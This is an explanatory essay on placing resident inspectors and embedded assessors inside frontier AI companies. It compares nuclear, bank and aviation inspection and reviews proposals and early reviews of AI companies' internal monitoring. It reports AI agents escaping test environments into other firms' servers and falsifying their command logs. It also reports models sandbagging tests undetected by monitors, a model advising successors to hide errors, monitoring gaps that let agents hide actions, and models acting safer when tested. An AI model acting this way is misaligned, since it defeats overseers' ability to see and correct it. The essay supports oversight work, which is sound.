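# Resident inspectors inside frontier AI companies and how they are likely to fail

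## What a resident inspector does, and the four steps from danger to correction

A resident inspector is a public official based at the site of one regulated firm. The United States has kept such inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and its bank and aviation regulators assign standing teams to the largest banks, airlines and aircraft makers. Several proposals would extend the practice to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside specialists a first, short look at their internal systems, and both chief executives have since promised to host more.

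Resident inspectors are easy to confuse with others who already check a company's safety work. A periodic auditor visits at set intervals to compare the company with set criteria. A pre-release tester probes a nearly finished AI model, usually over a remote connection, and learns a lot about the model but little about the company. An internal auditor is a company employee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses the term as corporate lawyers do, for a team that evaluates whether the company's risk management works, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. He concedes that management can still capture such a team.

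The newest role is the embedded assessor, a specialist from an independent private or non-profit body who works inside a developer under a contract with it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this role.

| Role | Who appoints | Who pays | Length of stay | What they may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector | A public authority | The authority, often from fees on the industry | Years at one site | Little in person; the authority can fine, restrict or shut down |
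| Periodic auditor | Usually the firm | Usually the firm | Days or weeks, repeated | Nothing; can refuse a clean opinion |
| Pre-release tester | The developer, by invitation | Varies: developer, donors or a government | Days or weeks before a launch | Nothing |
| Internal auditor | The firm, answering to its board | The firm | Indefinite | Nothing; reports to the board |
| Embedded assessor | The developer and the outside body, by contract | Depends on the contract | Six days and three weeks in the first two cases | Nothing; recommends, and may go to the board |

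The last column matters most. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has less personal power than the title suggests. He or she reports problems to the operator and the regulator's management, and the regulator decides whether to enforce. But the resident has the backing of the state, while the embedded assessor currently has only a contract.

### An ordinary week in three industries

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the purest form of resident inspection. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) counted 55 operating plants with 94 reactors in January 2026, and each site has at least two full-time residents with an office there, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector*. The inspectors start the day in the control room, where they learn the state of the plant from the operators. They then attend the "Plan of the Day" meeting with plant officials and make a morning report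 to the NRC regional office. After that they choose their own work. They walk through the buildings, watch tests and repairs, read the operators' logbooks and check whether the plant has fixed the faults recorded in its corrective-action files. Employees can also bring safety concerns directly to them.

The two residents at the Clinton plant in Illinois try to cover every room over a couple of weeks and drop in on the overnight shift (WGLT, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant*). One told WGLT that he wishes he had an electrical engineering degree one day and a mechanical one the next. He can be friendly with the staff but can't have dinner with them. The NRC also limits residents to ten years at one site, according to a 2026 job notice on USAJOBS.

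Section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the plant's owner to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual identity, security and radiation checks. The owner must also provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived.

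In 1979 Wisconsin Electric, a plant owner, proposed to meet inspectors at the door, hold an entrance meeting and supply an escort, arguing that the delay would be minor. According to the NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities*, the agency's lawyers disagreed and held that any delay at the gate beyond what regular employees bear is a violation. They accepted escorts for non-resident inspectors in vital or radioactive areas, and training or an escort for newcomers where the plant's own staff face the same requirement. Charnock and colleagues apply the same standard to AI by asking for access parity, which means giving an inspector the same access to systems, records and staff as an employee who does comparable safety work.

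The NRC counted about 150 residents in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Two at each of today's plants would make 110. The changes of 2026 kept that minimum of two per plant but reduced other inspection work. On March 25 the commissioners voted for a leaner programme that, together with earlier and proposed reductions, cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* describes a staff proposal, which the commissioners also accepted, to replace eight plant security inspection procedures with two.

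The agency justifies the cut by pointing to 25 years of improving performance. Officials told CNN that the cut would not affect resident inspectors (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). That holds for the number of residents, but less so for their work. The agency dropped five resident inspection procedures and moved their most important parts into others, and since 2025 inspectors have aimed for the minimum number of samples in each procedure, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Residents will spend some of the freed time helping with engineering inspections. The NRC may decide that the next generation of reactors needs no residents.

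The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also losing experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency as a whole had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. The count of two inspectors per plant is therefore a poor measure of how much inspection takes place.

Bank examiners spend less time walking about. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. A team spends most of its hours reading the reports that the bank sends daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. It spends the rest meeting people at the bank, from directors to specialists in one line of business, and doing a few deeper examinations that it plans a year ahead. Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New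 York, give an example of a question examiners ask in those meetings: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Examiners ask about the bank's own judgement of risk because they mostly test that rather than individual loans and trades.

Supervision is regulation that relies on continuing access to a firm's information and discretion about what to examine, rather than on fixed rules and periodic reports alone. The right to information matters more than whether examiners work in the firm's building. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has tended to station staff permanently at the largest ones, while British regulators tend not to. Federal law lets the Comptroller's examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

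The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has separate inspectors for airlines and factories. A certificate-management office, named after the certificate an airline needs to operate, oversees a large airline through principal inspectors for flight operations, maintenance and avionics. These inspectors and their staff ride in cockpits, check aircraft at the gate, visit repair bases and review manuals and training records. An airline must admit them at any time and place, and a captain must let an inspector with the right credentials into the cockpit. Factory inspectors examine a manufacturer's quality system, technical data and products.

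The FAA has never had the staff to check every design and part itself, so it delegates part of the official checking to the firm's own employees. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the agency put more of its own people on the factory floor.

### What there is to see at an AI developer

An inspector at an AI developer would mostly want to examine computer records and talk to the people who can explain them, since there is no turbine hall to inspect.

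Some of it concerns how the company makes a model. A training run can last for months and leaves a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way, as well as the settings that determined which behaviour earned a reward. Small errors in those settings can matter. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic found a technical mistake had tied rewards partly to the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model under that pressure may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing. An outsider who tests only the finished model would have trouble finding such a fault. Training ultimately produces the model weights, the numbers learned in the process, and anyone who copies them has the model.

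More of it concerns internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for research, coding, testing and operations. The inspector would want the logs of what AI agents did, a list of the systems and passwords each agent could reach, and the records of the monitors, which are programs (often other AI models) that flag suspicious behaviour for review. The inspector would also want to talk with staff. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell an on-site reviewer things in conversation that they would not put through a formal channel, possibly including concerns they have not raised with management.

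Two resident inspectors can walk through a power station like Clinton in a fortnight, but they could not read all of an AI developer's logs in a lifetime, so a person or a tool has to select what they read. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, then spent six days at OpenAI going through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They had to use AI tools for much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and the tools were often unreliable. They also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

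### The four steps

Between a danger inside a firm and its correction lie four stages. The inspector has to see the evidence, recognise that it means danger, and report it; then someone with power over the firm has to act. At a nuclear plant, a resident passes a leaking valve, judges that the leak matters, tells the operator and the regional office, and the operator repairs it or the NRC compels the repair. The scheme is a simplification, but it shows where an inspection regime can break, and a product of four probabilities captures the main point:

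P(corrected) = P(see) × P(recognise) × P(report) × P(act)

Each factor is the chance that a danger passes that step, given that it has passed the earlier ones. Even if each is 0.8, the regime corrects only about 41% of dangers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). If any one of the four falls to 0.2 and the others stay at 0.8, it corrects about 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any of the three industries, let alone for AI.

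The product still can't exceed its smallest factor, so effort is best spent on the weakest step. With three steps at 0.8 and one at 0.2, raising the three stronger steps to 0.95 lifts the total from 10% to 17%, while raising the weakest to 0.4 lifts it to 20%. If nobody at a developer has to respond to an inspector's findings, giving the inspector better access leaves the weakest step unchanged.

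In practice the steps are not independent, mainly because one cause can weaken several at once. The cause usually suspected is regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the regulated firm instead of the public. Capture can happen through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. For this reason, some US bank examiners face a one-year cooling-off period after leaving their post, during which they may not work for a firm they inspected. Capture can also be cultural, growing out of shared outlook, respect and daily contact, without any bribe or promise. Inspectors who have come to think like the firm look in fewer places, interpret what they find more favorably and report it less forcefully.

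This can raise the average share of dangers corrected even though some sites correct few of them. Suppose half of all sites have an excellent inspector, with a 0.95 chance of success at every step, and half have a captured one, with a 0.65 chance. The average at each step is still 0.8, and the average share of dangers corrected rises to about 50%, but the good sites correct 81% and the bad ones 18%. The average is the wrong measure for an industry with a handful of firms, where one bad site could be enough for a disaster.

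Later steps also affect earlier ones, because inspectors learn to write fewer reports if nothing ever happens after them. This is why designers of these schemes emphasize escalation, the set route by which an unresolved finding passes to someone with more power to act. The threshold for a finding matters too. In 2026 the NRC changed its test for which issues are more than minor, and it expects its inspectors to document fewer problems of very low significance as a result. That saves effort on trivia, but it also leaves fewer written records in which someone might notice a pattern.

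The formula does not account for the faults that firms find themselves, which are, or should be, the majority. An inspector adds only what the firm would have missed or left uncorrected. As an NRC employee told Nilsen, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

### When an old failure predicts a new one

Banking, nuclear power and aviation have decades of inspection failures to learn from, while AI has only a few months of experience. Predicting AI failures from these older ones requires checking whether the same causes are present at AI developers and whether the same failure has already happened there. If both are true, it is fair to predict that the failure will recur. If the causes are present but no case is known, the prediction rests on analogy alone and deserves less confidence. If the causes are absent, the older case is not evidence that inspection will fail the same way in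 AI.

Allison MacFarlane, a former chair of the NRC, traces the 2011 Fukushima meltdown to years of collusion between the Japanese government and the plant's operator, including self-inspections that overlooked safety problems. AI developers also do most of the checking of their own internal systems, and gaps in those checks have already let agents get onto other companies' servers. AI has no resident inspectorate yet, so collusion with one is a future risk.

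AI has few firms at the frontier, so a dedicated team of inspectors for each is affordable, as it is for eight large banks. But having so few firms probably makes capture worse, because inspectors with scarce skills have few places to work next except the firms they inspect.

The NRC will now run its main engineering inspection every three years, which is sensible for pumps and pipes. But AI developers change their monitoring continually, and Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about it may quickly become outdated. Infrequent inspection should therefore fail sooner in AI than it did in other industries, which is a reason to keep an inspector on site all the time.

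AI also has no agreed measure of safety. Nuclear engineers estimate the frequency of core damage, and the NRC grades its findings by colour, from green to red. Banks have capital ratios and loss models, though these have sometimes worked badly. An AI inspector who finds something odd has no such scale for judging how serious it is, and so will probably fail to recognise a danger more often than a nuclear inspector would.

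The last difference is that an AI model can hide its own faults, which a corroded pipe cannot do, and this has no real precedent. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents learned to falsify the record of their own commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed. OpenAI has also found that its Astra model, when prompted, can deliberately underperform on tests without being caught by monitors built to detect this. Banking comes closest, since bankers have hidden losses from examiners, but an examiner could question those bankers under oath. The experience of older industries therefore probably makes this part of inspection look easier than it will be.

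## Proposals to place inspectors inside AI companies

Proposals for inspecting AI developers from the inside differ mainly in who would send the inspector and what the sender could do about a bad finding. Only some would put government staff on site. A public supervisor could send staff there when that helped, while inspectors from a rival state would have to work there. California and Illinois rely on private auditors instead, and the outsiders now working with Anthropic and OpenAI come from private organisations that the companies chose.

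Almost all of this happened within about a year. In 2025 California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. At that time, the idea of supervising AI developers the way regulators supervise banks appeared mostly in academic papers. In March 2026 METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks, the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems. Over the summer METR and Redwood Research carried out a six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. In a separate project there from July 21 to August 11, each group had one researcher look for holes in OpenAI's monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The chief executives made their pledges in September, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed up their first longer-term assessors in October and November.

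### Supervisors from a government

Peter Wills argues for public supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The regulator he proposes could forbid, delay or undo a model's deployment, or order changes to it. Those powers would also protect the regulator's access to information, because a developer that withheld a document would risk having the regulator stop its next launch.

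A supervisor of this kind would work much as bank examiners do, with a standing team for each developer. The team would start by examining how the company manages risk rather than the model itself. It would also receive automatic feeds from the company's monitors and investigate further where something looked wrong, for instance by trying to repeat a safety test that had gone surprisingly well.

One argument for resident inspectors is that a developer can learn to satisfy a fixed questionnaire but will find it harder to prepare for an examiner who can ask for anything. Another is that danger can also arise between launches, during training or internal use, when a regulator that only checks new products would miss it. Only three to six American companies work at the frontier, and they could pay for their inspectors through fees, as banks do. If dozens of companies became able to build such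 models, the regulator would have to reserve full supervision for a few of them.

The team probably doesn't need to be based permanently at the company. Most of the evidence is digital, so officials could read much of it from their own offices. The main exception is close study of a model's weights, which is safest on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues favour working on site, though they accept that an assessor could in theory do the job with the access of a remote employee. Part of the difference is that a regulator that can compel documents and testimony needs chance conversations with staff less than an assessor who has only a contract.

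In September 2026 senators negotiated over another version, which would give government auditors the power to test models. Testing does not require officials to be on site, and on its own it would teach them more about the model than about the company. The negotiations had produced nothing binding by mid-November, when California governor Gavin Newsom was still complaining about the lack of federal AI rules. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the new Senate would have to start again.

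### Inspectors from a rival state

"Whole-Lab Inspection" proposes a way for the United States and China to verify each other's compliance if they agreed to slow AI development. Government staff from each country would inspect the other's laboratories on site, looking for violations of the agreement rather than unsafe practices.

Having rival governments inspect each other's AI companies would remove most of the worry about capture, since a Chinese official is unlikely to hope for a job at an American developer. But the host would want to show as little as possible, because the inspectors could also be spying. The closest existing practice is the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection of nuclear material, although the Agency sends international staff rather than a rival's own officials. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded assessors might one day check commitments to slow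 down AI development. That could give the other side some proof of compliance without admitting foreign officials, if it trusted the assessors. The United States and China currently have no slowdown to verify.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

California leaves checking AI models to private organisations, which it regulates. Governor Newsom signed two laws to do this in September 2026. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a similar bill, would also rely on licensed private verifiers.

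More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement supporting independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Bauer-Kahan is concerned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge.

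The two California laws define who counts as a verifier, but a general duty to use one would need further legislation. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore visits only periodically, and the audit can be only as demanding as the rules. In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, but the outsiders can often do this without entering the company.

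California was considering a requirement to embed independent third parties in frontier AI companies when Governor Newsom named four experts to advise him on September 23, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

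Newsom released the resulting report on November 18. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Neither the governor's office nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* listed a duty to embed anyone among the recommendations. But verifying a training run while it is under way would be hard without access to internal systems, so the testing requirement could still lead to something like embedding.

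The panel also wants California to license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical competence. It asks the state to consider assigning verifiers to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own. A private specialist licensed and assigned by the state would be close to a public inspector, but would not receive a public salary. The panel would also let officials act on a bad report by ordering an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

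Several smaller recommendations would help the state decide where to look by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of this is law yet. Legislators could propose bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California is still working out how to apply SB 53, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that its choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

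### Assessors whom the companies invite

Companies moved faster than legislators, but on their own terms. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators to verify that developers follow the safety practices they announce. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing to anything.

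The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but commits them to less. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) signed it in late September. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and does not place officials inside the companies. A company could meet the auditing commitment by hiring an auditor who works entirely off-site.

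Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, set out its own proposals in two posts on September 29 and 30. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving evaluators the same level of access as employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific claims about safety, and that the evaluator try to verify or falsify each one and publish the result. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

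Testing claims gives the company and the assessor a definite question and makes a vague reassurance harder to write. But because the claims guide the work, the assessor may never look at a danger that nobody thought to make a claim about.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, take a broader approach. They want assessors eventually to have enough freedom to find problems nobody had listed. They reduce the design of an assessment to seven questions.

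| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | From infrastructure, staff and documents | All of these, with access parity and a stated reason for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously |
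| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses; periodically; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
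| Who hears of a serious concern? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body |

The options in the rows on length, publication and escalation run from weak to strong, so readers can use them to make rough comparisons between arrangements. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developer intends. Under the proposal, assessors would check it throughout the model's life rather than just before release.

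The paper acknowledges that all this takes time and can slow other work at both organisations. To reduce the burden, it suggests standard contract templates and a dedicated liaison at the company. Developers may also fear that an assessor will find something embarrassing or legally awkward. The paper proposes agreed procedures for publication and redaction, which should help protect trade secrets but will not make companies less worried about unfavourable findings. If a developer can't yet manage continuous assessment, the paper accepts periodic visits of flexible length as an interim step, but not as an equivalent.

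### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Amodei had promised an ongoing arrangement rather than a one-time visit, so in length of stay this is the closest any arrangement has come so far to what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

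Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

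Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison holds in that both groups work inside the company with a desk and a laptop. It fails on appointment, because a bank can't choose its examiners and Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but the company itself applies this test.

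OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Of the four, Apollo Research has the most clearly defined job. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

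In line with its own principles, Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that hard testing does not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The last claim supports the others, because a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces. Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training rewards and the other on testing, internal use and detection.

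METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training that rewards some of a model's behaviour), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but the assessment covers only that run for now. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitoring. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

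Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in training and look for what the tests miss. Like a bank examiner, it will review the company's own checks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will also consider how OpenAI could improve the tests.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct faults in them. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for this work, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He is right that it differs from inspection. The work may well make the models safer, but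 people who help to fix a training run are badly placed to judge it independently.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented it as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks for less, and in his reading ignored the September pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow and said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two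 other safety employees, so he isn't neutral, but he knows better than most what evaluators need.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is a fair defence of a pilot, and the company has called this a first phase. It is less convincing as an answer to the charge of a broken promise, because Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier, also without standards to follow.

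There is also a gap in what the four will cover. Charnock and colleagues ask for assessment of monitoring, alignment, and the security controls and permissions of internal agents. OpenAI's programme deals mainly with alignment and monitoring, and none of the four's announced tasks is to assess agent permissions. Yet the Hugging Face attack began when agents escaped the environment meant to contain them.

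That same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over that attack and what he described as dozens of other losses of control. A court can punish OpenAI after the fact, but the suit does not place an inspector inside the company. As of December 2026, none of the schemes below has stationed a government official at a frontier AI developer.

| Scheme | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Power | Status, December 2026 |
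|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor (Wills) | A public regulator | Probably developers, through fees | Whatever the regulator demands; government staff on site when useful | Can block, delay, change or undo a deployment | Academic proposal |
| Government auditor (Senate talks) | The federal government | Undecided | Models to test; presence on site not essential | Can test models | No law; a new Congress sits in January |
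| Rival-state inspector (Whole-Lab Inspection) | The other government | For the two governments to settle | The whole laboratory; foreign government staff on site | Can report a violation to the home government | Proposal; no slowdown agreement to verify |
| Private verifier (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | By contract, under state standards; no government staff on site | Gives an assessment | Signed in September 2026 |
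| Private verifier (California panel) | Possibly the state | Developers, through fees | Testing at every stage; no government staff required on site | State could order an emergency shutdown | Recommendation; Becerra promises quick action in January |
| Annual auditor (Illinois' SB 315) | The developer | The developer | What a compliance audit needs; no government staff on site | Gives an opinion | Duty written into SB 315 |
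| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Depends on the contract | Close to that of risk assessment staff; private staff on site | Can publish and recommend | Started by October 2026 |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Depends on the contract | Differs by assessor and task; private staff only | Can publish and recommend, within agreed limits | Agreements announced in November 2026 |

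## What being on site adds

The argument for stationing an inspector inside an AI developer has five premises:

1. The gravest risks may arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, before release.
2. These risks depend on the company's live systems and working habits.
3. Outsiders can't see those systems and habits.
4. Someone who is continuously present can.
5. The company can correct what an inspector sees early.

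The evidence for the first two claims is good. The third is too strong as stated, and most of the evidence for the last two comes from banks.

### Dangers that arise before release

A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that a model trained to work on long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, started monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

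The Hugging Face attack also began during internal testing, as did three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards and one by a Meta model that came to light in August. According to Charnock and colleagues, the models in the Anthropic and Meta cases reached the internet through misconfigured test environments.

A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the leading developers plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have made such a deployment hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

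Serious problems therefore do arise before release, but the claim that the most serious ones will too is still a forecast. If a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, the harm comes after release, and a pre-release tester may be well placed to catch that risk. A resident inspector would mainly help with problems inside the company.

Much of that depends on the company's own software and routines. At Anthropic, METR found a flaw in how the company's systems attributed the activity of internal agents, which could make some of that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model would not have revealed the flaw, which was in the systems around it. Nor would it reveal the company's habits, such as whether anyone reads a monitor's alerts.

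Every copy of a model has the same tendency to deceive, so an outsider with a copy of the right model can study that tendency without knowing anything about the developer's routines.

### What outsiders can already learn

Testing from outside is getting harder. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, frontier models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, and some then underperform or act safer than they are. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to what happens inside the model as it computes.

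A model can recognise a test even when the tester works in the developer's office. Records of the model's real work should help more than moving the tester on site, since a model doing an ordinary job has less reason to suspect a test. The developer holds those records but can share them with people outside the company.

METR's risk report shows how much companies can share. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report covering all four. Some findings drew on the separate on-site review at Anthropic, but the exercise did not depend on placing staff inside every company.

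Someone on site can compare what the company says with what its staff do. Outsiders can learn about internal systems from what the company sends them, but they struggle to check whether it is complete or up to date. A developer could build a replica of its systems for remote testers, but the developer changes its models, tools and permissions so often that the replica would soon be out of date.

### What the first assessors found

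Assessors have completed three reviews on site, all of them short.

| Review | Time on site | People | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring (March 2026) | Three weeks | One from METR | Some of the internal monitoring and security systems | One person; only part of the systems |
| The Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI (summer 2026) | Six days over three visits | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | Agent transcripts, message-board entries, answers from staff | Mostly one week of activity; no use of the main model; no direct access to infrastructure data |
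| OpenAI's agent monitoring (July 21 to August 11, 2026) | Three weeks | One each from METR and Redwood Research | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Public summary only; fixes not verified |

The review at Anthropic happened because an employee there proposed it. METR's researcher red-teamed the monitoring, deliberately attacking it to see where it would fail, and found several previously unknown weaknesses, including the flaw in attributing agent activity.

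The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was supposed to take two days, but OpenAI invited the three investigators back twice, partly because the first data it provided had gaps. The investigators asked how OpenAI had put the data together and requested a fuller set of transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concentrated on July 7 to 13.

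They could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. This meant they could not rerun the model under slightly different conditions to see what had triggered its behavior. They could reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but had fewer ways to find out why.

In the third review, METR and Redwood estimated that 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The other 6% to 25% was outside the system. This estimate is the most useful number from the pilots, because testing a finished model could not have produced it.

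The two researchers also found weaknesses that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors, and a possible way for coding agents to exceed their permissions. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked this. The researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't say what OpenAI had redacted from it, though they expect future reviews to be more transparent.

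All three reviews produced findings, which is encouraging, but the companies had invited the assessors to examine systems that few outsiders had examined before, and a first look would probably find something whoever did it. No one has compared these reviews with the work of an equally skilled remote team or of extra company staff.

None of the three reviews was continuous either. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the third review, and the findings describe the system as it stood on or before July 21. At Anthropic, METR's researcher had left before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic did not notice the break-ins at first. A resident inspector would still have been there, though they might have missed the break-ins too.

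### What happened when bank supervisors left

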